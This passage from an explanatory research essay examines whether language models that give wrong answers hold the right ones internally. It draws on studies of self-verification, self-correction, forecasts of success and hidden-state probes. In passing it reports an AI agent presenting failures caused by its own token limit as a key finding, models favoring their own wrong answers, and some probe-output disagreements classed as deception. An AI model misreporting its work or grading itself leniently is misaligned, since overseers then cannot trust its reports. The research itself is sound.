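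For example, suppose a birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model always names a date and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Here $\delta$ is 0, so the inequality gives a generation error of at least 363/364. The actual error is 364/365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier given a related bound for facts like birthdays that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

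A base model can therefore make many errors without ignoring anything it knows, because its probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The inequality also lets us infer good recognition from good generation. If a model generates errors 10% of the time and the two correction terms are negligible, classifying by its probabilities gets at most 5% of the test wrong.

The inequality does not imply that a model that recognizes right answers well will also generate them well. In the invented scores for *The Salt Ledger*, the model gave Hale a probability of 57%, Marsh 35% and Orde 8%. If there are 998 other wrong names, all with almost no probability, there are 1,000 wrong names in total and the cut-off is 0.1%. The classifier then accepts Hale, Marsh and Orde and rejects everyone else. Its only mistakes are accepting Hale and Orde, who together make up 0.1% of the test, so it is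 99.9% accurate even though the model names a wrong author 65% of the time. The inequality still holds because it only requires a generation error of at least about 0.1%.

The test was easy because most of the names in it were ones the model would never have given. It rarely included Hale, the wrong answer the model was most likely to give. Davidson and colleagues likewise point out, in discussing how to choose wrong answers for a test, that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

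The two error rates run on different scales, so the factor of 2 doesn't mean that generation is twice as hard as recognition. A model with no information gets half of a balanced test wrong, but it gets nearly every open question with many possible answers wrong. The result also doesn't apply to a chatbot's stated verdicts, which come from a separate computation. Chatbots may also have a large $\delta$, because their later training no longer aims only at matching text. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that always replies "I don't know" and so makes no errors.

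### When right answers are rare

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time. When it judges answers, it accepts 90% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones, so it would score 90% on a test with equal numbers of each. If it draws 100 independent answers, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

If the model drafts 100 answers, checks them and reports one picked at random from those it accepts, it will be wrong about five times out of six. On average, 2 of the drafts are right and 98 are wrong. The model accepts 1.8 of the right answers and 9.8 of the wrong ones, so only about 16% of the accepted answers (1.8 out of 11.6) are right.

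The reliability of an accepted answer depends heavily on how often the model produces a right one. The figures below are for the same judge, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Share of drafts that are right | Share of accepted drafts that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Accuracy on balanced pairs therefore overstates how useful a model's recognition is on the questions it usually fails, which are the ones that matter for whether it knew better. If the model produces a right answer only 2% of the time, it would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong answers, instead of 10%, for half of the answers it accepts to be right.

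Davidson and colleagues propose a correction for this. They weight accuracy by how often wrong answers will come up, then subtract the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. On balanced pairs, the model in the example scores 90%, which is 40 points better than that judge's 50%. When 98% of answers are wrong, a judge that rejects every answer scores 98%, and the model is 8 points worse. The correction undervalues the model's verdicts in one way, because a judge that rejects every answer never finds a right one. Choosing only from answers the model accepts raises the success rate from 2% to about 16%, though this is still far short of being able to give the right answer.

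The 87% also assumes that the model has a 2% chance on this particular question. If 2% is its average over many questions, the model might always be right on one question in 50 and never on the others, in which case drawing more answers would not help.

### Judging single items and listing all of them

When a question has several right answers, a model can leave some out of its list and then accept each of them when asked. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with short lists of words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, a model judged whether each word fit the rule, one word at a time. In another, it had to list all the words that fit in one go, without reasoning first. The words were in the prompt both times, so the model did not have to recall them.

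The researchers scored both tasks by F1, which is high only when the model includes most of the words that fit and few that don't. A perfect score is 1. Across four Qwen2.5 models, F1 rose from 0.60 for the smallest to 0.77 for the largest on judging, and from 0.26 to 0.48 on listing. Judging scored 0.25 to 0.34 higher than listing at every size. Part of this gap came from the format, since scores rose somewhat when the models could tick items instead of writing them out.

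When the same models wrote the rule as a short computer program, the programs picked out the right words with an F1 of about 0.99, better than the models' own judgments. The prompt had stated the rule, so the models mostly had to restate it, but their success shows that they had not misunderstood the task. Letting a model reason before it answered also narrowed the gap, from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1.

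If a model leaves "balloon" off a list of words with double letters and then agrees that it belongs there, it may never have checked the word while writing the list, even though it had both the word and the rule available. The omission therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model disregarded anything. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that the model could have checked the word if it had been free to reason, so how much the omission counts against a model depends on whether the task allowed reasoning.

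No simple rule determines whether a computer program is correct. Chen and colleagues had models judge whether given programs were correct and write tests that should accept every correct program. The models judged programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones, often because the tests enforced requirements that weren't in the task description. Reasoning narrowed this gap for Opus but did not help GPT-5.1. The comparison somewhat favors judging, because the models judged a balanced selection of programs.

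Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models generated correct outputs that they could not tell apart from wrong ones when asked.

### Two meanings of the same term

Some papers use "generation-verification gap" for nearly the opposite situation, in which a model generates right answers but nobody manages to pick them out. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define it as

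$$\text{Pass@}K - \text{success rate},$$

where Pass@$K$ is the share of questions for which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is right, and the success rate is the share for which the selection method chooses a right one. By this definition, Codex-S had a gap of 33 points on HumanEval when the researchers chose among its 100 attempts by the model's own probabilities.

The model that is right 2% of the time has a large gap in both senses. It judges answers far better than it generates them, and it has an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer in $K$ samples but only a 16% chance of selecting one, a 71-point gap. A better judge would widen the gap between recognition and generation but narrow the gap between Pass@$K$ and success. A method reported to have "shrunk the gap" may therefore have improved recognition rather than generation.

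Other models can choose among a model's answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues selected answers from Llama 3.3 70B by combining the scores of many reward models and judge models, each of which was unreliable and prone to accepting wrong answers. The selected answers were right 87.7% of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics tasks. Llama therefore often had a right answer among its samples, but this doesn't show that it could have identified that answer itself.

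## Experiments in which models judge their own answers

A developer who samples many answers from a model has to choose among them, and the cheapest way is to have the same model judge them. Researchers have asked models to grade their own work since at least 2022, and the early results conflicted.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models answer questions, showed each model its own answer, and asked whether the answer was true. They took the probability of the reply "true" as the model's verdict. With a few examples in the prompt, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that roughly 70% of the answers they gave a 70% chance of being true were right. The verdicts improved when a model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question, which it did not have when it wrote the answer. The researchers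 also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would get it right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' ability to write an answer, to tell whether an answer has a flaw, and to write a critique that explains the flaw. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". Their measurements did not establish whether the models were unable to articulate any such knowledge or were able to but didn't, which is the distinction at issue here.

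West, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported something like the reverse gap in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Models of text and images often produced better work than people, but were worse than people at picking the right option from a set or answering questions about what they had just produced. A good answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. The result doesn't mean that models generate right answers more often than they recognize them, because it compares models with people.

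Later work suggested that self-grading is less dependable. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models are bad at locating a reasoning error but can often fix it once someone tells them where it is. So when a model doesn't correct a mistake, it may not have looked for it, may have missed it, or may have been unable to fix it.

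### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025) tried to isolate the first of these possibilities in *Self-Correction Bench*. The benchmark places the same wrong answer either at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, or at the end of the user's message. The model continues the reply in the first condition and begins a new one in the second. The two conditions differ only in the marker that shows whose turn it is. If a model reaches the right answer only in the second condition, it was able to solve the problem.

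The wrong answers came from three sets. The first has 286 trivial questions with answers such as 1 + 1 = 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake into each of 1,313 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The third has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. Tsui ran 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first, at temperature 0, and another model compared their final answers with the correct ones.

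The blind spot, as Tsui defines it, is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 90% of errors in user messages and 45% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of correct final answers. Its last column is for replies in which Tsui added "Wait" right after the error.

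| Problems | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder problems, real model errors | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-14B from fewer than 1%. Two closed models on which the experiment could be run, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

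Models that reason before answering had a small or negative blind spot. The Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. With reasoning still off, adding "Wait" raised the rate from 4.5% to 79.3%. The weights were the same each time, so a lack of stored knowledge can't explain the 4.5% rate.

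Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two collections written by reasoning models the typical example has 30 to 170 of them. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76%, and its accuracy on school mathematics after an error in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they can hardly have taught the model how to solve the problems, and probably taught it that it can change course partway through a reply.

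### What the word "Wait" adds

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word does not indicate where the error is or what the right answer would be, and adding it does not change the weights, so whatever the model needed to solve the problem must already have been in the network and the prompt. By the test that Chen and colleagues applied to Codex, the model was capable of the right answer, since a better prompt was enough to produce it. The repair therefore suggests that the ability was present but had not been triggered.

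It is much less clear that the model had judged its answer to be wrong. In ordinary text, people write "Wait" in the middle of a calculation when they notice a mistake, so a program that continues text will tend to follow the word with a correction. On that reading, the judgment that the answer was wrong came from the researcher, who added the word, and the model supplied the correction.

Adding "Wait" after right answers too could test whether a model had recognized its errors. If it had, it should keep the right answers and retract the wrong ones. Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the reported accuracies can't show whether the models would have kept right answers.

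An experiment with coding agents, models that use tools to complete tasks in many steps, comes close to the missing control. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that finished code was correct, then repeated the request with an instruction to look for bugs first. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points for code that failed and 11 points for code that worked, so the instruction made it more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points for failing code and 8 for working code, and Gemini 3 Pro by 18 and 5. The instruction may have led those two models to actually check the code, though with 100 tasks the difference between failing and working code was not statistically significant for either model.

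The comparison between the model's reply and the user's message is open to a similar doubt. When "The answer is 3." appears in the model's reply, the reply is complete and the model can naturally stop there. When it appears in a user's message, the model has to respond, and it may work out 1 + 1 afresh without ever assessing the 3. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of whose turn comes next, and so limits the conclusions to "conversational role".

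A test on hidden states fits either reading. Tsui measured the average difference between the model's hidden states at the end of an error in a user message and at the end of the same error in the model's own reply. While the model processed an error in its own reply, Tsui shifted its hidden state toward the user-message condition. Llama 3.1 8B then recovered from 26% of errors in school mathematics instead of 2%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. At the strongest setting, the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as though it were answering its own text as a message. "Wait" barely moved the hidden state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

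Self-Correction Bench therefore gives good evidence that models leave some errors uncorrected even though they are able to correct them. This may be because nothing prompted the model to check for errors. In that case, the model did not ignore a judgment that it was wrong, because it never made one.

### Models that accept their own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked models to check their own answers and got poor results, which suggests that the models were missing more than a check. They tested six small open models that take images as well as text, using five sets of questions about medical images. After each model answered a question, the researchers started a new conversation and asked the same model whether that answer was correct.

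The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts on right and wrong answers together were mistaken 48.5% of the time. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

A model that calls almost every answer correct would produce some of these numbers, so Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. They estimated how much the odds of accepting a wrong answer rose when the judge had written it, adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, all clearly above 1.

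Suppose a judge accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 78% of its own wrong answers, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. With a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

This seems at first to contradict Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, in which models usually corrected an error when it was presented as someone else's text. In the medical study, the judge could tell that an answer was its own only by recognizing it, and it accepted its own errors more readily than anyone else's.

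### Planted errors and natural ones

The two results are compatible if planted errors differ in kind from natural ones. Hardly any current model would conclude on its own that 1 + 1 is 3, so a model shown this answer can use its intact arithmetic to reject it. A model's own mistake is more likely to come from something the network has got wrong, and the same network then judges the answer. If training has linked *The Salt Ledger* to Edwin Hale, the link will favor Hale both when the model answers and when it reviews the answer.

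If this explanation is right, relabeling should do little for errors that models have made themselves, and Tsui's data can test this. Tsui collected small models' wrong answers from two existing test sets and included each in a user message to the model that had produced it. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, compared with 62% to 91% for the errors in the main experiment. The harder problems in the main experiment contained real mistakes by language models, though seldom the tested model's own, and their rate of 62% lies between the rates for the models' own errors and those for the other errors in that experiment.

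In a second test, Jin and colleagues had the models answer the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, so that it couldn't bias them. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. A misconception can explain this result, but a tendency to agree with a proposed answer can't. Chance explains some of the matches, because some medical image questions have only two possible answers.

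Both tests share a weakness. Natural errors come disproportionately from hard questions, and a model may fail to correct them because of that difficulty, whether or not it has a particular misconception. When Tsui left out the olympiad-level problems from one set, the share of corrected errors rose from between 6% and 10% to between 10% and 13%. The odds ratios are better evidence here, since they compare verdicts on errors that are all wrong answers to medical questions. But a model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while it may know the answers to some of the questions that other models got wrong. That would raise the odds ratio even if no model favored its own work.

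Whether a model fails because of a misconception or because the question is beyond its ability hardly matters to whether it knew better, since in both cases it had no correct judgment to act on. The reconciliation is therefore fairly convincing, and it implies that the headline figure of 64.5% is a poor guide to ordinary failures. Tsui also says that the figure describes the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

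Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of a model's errors that it had the knowledge to catch, but the true share may be lower. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right one time in ten, depending on the wording. A researcher who collects its failures and asks again in different words will see about 10% right answers, even if the model hasn't recognized any errors. To rule this out, the researcher would have to ask the same questions again without showing the wrong answers, and count how many more the model gets right when the wrong answers are shown. The true share could also be higher, since a wrong answer in the prompt may mislead the model as well as alert it to the error.

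Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. Their method finds the smallest visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival one, then asks the model to look for that feature without showing it either answer. In a first trial, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that models had accepted, and 12.1% of the right ones. In some cases, then, the model could have got more from the image than its wrong answer reflected. But the check relied on an observation that the model had not been asked to make when it first answered, so the verdict was a later judgment.

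Models in such studies often favor their own work, but not always. When Kaddour and colleagues had models rate code, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than code from another company's model, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

The same question arises with professional work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's routine tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard. If a model preferred its own cluttered chart to a designer's clean one, that preference would reverse the aesthetic gap that Davidson and colleagues describe, and it would not be evidence that the model knew better when it drew the chart.

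*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more factual error from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had the limit and the empty runs available when it wrote this, and a person looking at both might well have realized that the limit caused the failures, but nothing in the episode indicates that GPT-6 Astra had realized it.

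### Reviewing in a fresh session

Many users ask a model to check its work in the same conversation where it did the work. The earlier instructions and reasoning are then still in the model's context, and they might bias the review. The same context might also help the review, because the model can draw on hidden states from when it wrote the text.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews done in the original session with reviews done in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed every piece in four ways: once in the original session, twice in the original session, in a fresh session with the original request, and in a fresh session with only the piece. Song scored the reviews by F1.

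| Review | Share of errors found | Share of findings that were real errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, piece only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, and the difference was statistically significant, but the two reviews were also written in different languages. The fresh-session review also did better than a single review in the original session, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

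In the first version, Song claimed a clear advantage there too, based on the first of three runs, the only one in which the fresh session came first. While reusing the records, Song found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had created the results files. Song could not confirm that a model had written them and excluded the run. The advantage would have been significant with that run included, so the conclusion depends on excluding it. The remaining runs are also unverified.

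Song's remaining result is that a model found about as many planted errors in its own session as in a fresh one, a little more than a quarter in each. This doesn't refute Tsui, because Self-Correction Bench didn't ask the model to check anything. Song's model was explicitly asked for a review in every condition, and that request may have the same effect as "Wait". The result does suggest that once a model has been asked to check, it matters little whether it can see the session in which it produced the answer.

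Even a clean result could not have shown that the model knew of an error when it made it, because Song added the errors afterwards. The experiment would be more informative about timing if it used the model's own mistakes. If a model found more of those in the original session than in a fresh one with the same visible history, something left over from the writing must have helped, and the obvious candidates are hidden states that existed when it went wrong. That comparison is hard to arrange, because a model that receives the same text will compute much the same hidden states again.

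### Forecasts made before the attempt

In the experiments described so far, models judged their answers after giving them. If a model instead predicts whether it will succeed before it answers, the prediction cannot be a reaction to an answer it has already written.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers turned off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast. All the models overestimated their success, but most were somewhat better than chance, as measured by AUC, at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail.

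A second experiment tested whether models act on such forecasts. A model received nine offers of work in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and it could decline any of them. With a probability $p$ of success, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

dollars, so a model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever $p$ is above one half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the true chance was 50%. A model that put its chance at 80% would have expected to make 60 cents on an offer that was worth nothing on average.

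The models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, though many of the larger models were somewhat averse to risk. Those probabilities were too high, so the choices were worse than they could have been. The fit between choices and stated probabilities counts against the idea that the models disregarded what they knew, since a model that privately had a better estimate and ignored it should have made choices that fit its stated estimate badly. A model could have misstated its estimate and then acted on the misstatement, but nothing in the setup would have rewarded that.

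In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step, and once more after submitting their solution. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUC for their final estimates than for those after the first step, even though by the end the models had seen the problem, their own work and often some test results. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, including on tasks they were about to fail.

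Kaddour and colleagues found the same pattern on 100 harder tasks, using a separate copy of the model for each estimate. The copy that judged before the attempt could read the existing code but not run it, and the copy that judged afterwards also saw the proposed solution.

| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted afterwards | AUC beforehand | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
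| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With so few tasks, none of the differences in AUC is significant, but they show no sign of the advantage that recognition is supposed to have. On one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the code failed. The copy that judged beforehand had put the chance of success at 45%, mainly because a solver without outside documentation would not know the exact setting that the browser engine expects. The copy that saw the finished code found its logic sound and put the chance at 82%.

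In that case, one run of the model had a correct worry before a different run wrote the code and made the error. Experiments that rely on later verdicts could not have shown this. The run that wrote the code may never have had the worry, or may have had it and seen no way to look up the setting.

### Dating a judgment by asking for it

Questioning a model after it has failed cannot by itself show that the model knew better, even if the researcher carefully hides authorship or clears the history, because the verdict comes from a later computation. Such experiments can show what a model is able to do, and they do so quite convincingly when the error is planted and one word repairs it. When the error is the model's own, they mostly show that the model is no better at judging the answer than it was at producing it.

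Forecasts are correctly timed, because the model makes them before it answers, but they test whether it can predict its own error rather than whether it knows the right answer. Suppose a researcher stops a model just after it has read the question about *The Salt Ledger*, asks how likely it is to name the right author, and lets a copy continue from the same point without the interruption. If the model puts its chances at 20% and the copy replies "Edwin Hale" without expressing doubt, the model had access to a sign that it would probably be wrong and could have written "I don't know" instead. That doesn't show it knew that Ruth Marsh wrote the book, and with AUCs around 0.6, forecasts are only weak signs of error.

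The researcher could test whether the model favored Marsh at that moment by asking about Marsh, but the question would supply the name. Asking for a list of possible authors with probabilities avoids this. If a model put Marsh first on the list and then answered "Hale" every time, it would be hard to argue that it didn't know better. But writing the list takes computation that the copy never ran, so the list might contain a judgment that the copy had not made. All behavioral experiments have this problem, because a model has to do more computation to report what it had already worked out. Examining hidden states saved at the end of the question doesn't require the model to report anything.

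## Probes that find the right answer inside a model that gave the wrong one

Probes often pick out the right answer to a question the model got wrong. Whether this shows that the model knew better depends on how much of the probe's success came from its labeled examples and the researcher's candidate answers.

### From yes-or-no questions to free answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model represents as true without using its output or any labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and saved the hidden state of each. Their probe gives the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

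$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The squared bracket is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The two terms add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but to 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Any property that holds for exactly one of the two texts would satisfy this rule, so the probe may detect what most people would say instead of what is true.

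The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 62.8% for the models' own outputs. Burns and colleagues also shifted the cut-off for the outputs so that each model gave each of the two answers half the time. This raised the outputs' accuracy to 67.2%, so about half of the probe's lead came from the models' bias toward one answer.

They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, much as Chen and colleagues did with buggy code. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The information about the right answer was therefore still in the network when the output got worse. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined such disagreements between probes and outputs, attributed most of them to "different prediction pathways", and classed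 only a small number as deception.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, moved from yes-or-no questions to answers that models wrote freely. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found that probes work best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On a set of trivia questions, a probe at this position detected Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score computed from the output logits and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

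A probe used at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Like the forecasts that Barkan and colleagues collected before each attempt, the probe is used at the right time but predicts only whether the model will answer correctly.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Those cases also had the most room for improvement. The researchers suggest that mechanisms favoring likely text may override those favoring truth. That would be disregarded knowledge, but they did not test the idea.

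A probe trained on one set of questions seldom did better on another set than the output logits did. The exceptions were mostly pairs of sets that require similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, this is evidence against treating what the probes detect as a general belief about truth.

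### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

A probe that detects errors may only register uncertainty. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared different answers to the same question. They define how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which the right one gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

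Here $S$ is a method for scoring an answer to question $q$, $a$ is a right answer and $\tilde a$ is a wrong one. $K$ is close to an AUC computed separately for each question rather than pooled across questions. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities.

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the model had read the question and a proposed answer. The study compared this score with three external ones: the probability that the model would generate the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model would call the answer correct if asked.

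Gekhman and colleagues tested the models on roughly 1,700 questions about who wrote a book, whom a person married, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they took each model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more, and had another model mark them all. If the dataset's answer was not among the samples, they added it.

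One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B's scores ranked them as follows.

| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating it | BMW | 3 of 8 |
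| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so if the best external score put 50% of pairs in the right order, the probe would put 70% in the right order. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, largely because Llama's P(True) already ranked answers well. A large gap can therefore reflect poor external scores, not just informative internal states.

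On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On about one in six of these questions (9% of the total), the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Luck is unlikely to explain this. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 in the study, and a random ranking would put a single right answer ahead of 60 wrong ones less than 2% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues call such a ranking perfect knowledge, but a probe can produce one without rating any answer as likely to be right. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" 8.0%, just above 6.5% for "BMW Group". With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have rejected all six answers.

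These models also could not have used most of this knowledge by drafting answers and choosing among them. Their most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. When the probe chose from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only to 23.7%, but it reached 32.0% once the researchers added the missing right answers to the list. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only one point from choosing among its samples. Sampling and selecting would show that a model was capable of the right answer, but it fails in the most striking cases, so they fit inaccessible knowledge better than disregarded knowledge.

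### When the options are already in the question

Gekhman's probe reads a hidden state that the model computed after a candidate answer appeared in the text. Multiple-choice questions avoid this timing problem because the prompt lists all the candidates, so a researcher can save the hidden state just before the model picks one.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on such hidden states. A knowledge probe learned to predict the right option, and a prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows how often each model was right and how many points higher the knowledge probe scored.

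| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM (science and technology) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

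On about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this answer only 13% to 27% of the time, depending on the question set, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model encodes. But the probe was trained on labeled questions from the same benchmark, so it could have scored higher just by learning that "undetermined" is often right there, without any better information about the individual questions.

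TruthfulQA also has regularities. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that separates right from wrong answers on this benchmark with an AUC of 0.715, using only six features of an answer's text, such as its length and the number of negations. The probe's lead is therefore largest on two benchmarks whose construction could have helped it.

The probe also had labeled examples for the science questions but gained almost nothing, so labels don't always produce a gap. The results may differ from those on Gekhman's factual questions because these models can use what they recognize when the options are shown. Gekhman's questions were also about more obscure facts.

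### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) present the main challenge to claims of hidden knowledge in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They argue that much of what probes find can be read from the model's output scores without a probe.

Researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right in exactly half the cases.

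A linear probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument that were not in its training set. The logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.89. Most of the information missing from the model's answers was therefore present in its output scores.

The model answers YES whenever this margin is above 0. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.3. All six are positive, so the model answers YES each time and gets three right. Yet if each valid conclusion is paired with each invalid one, the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, which is an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.7 would make five of the six answers right.

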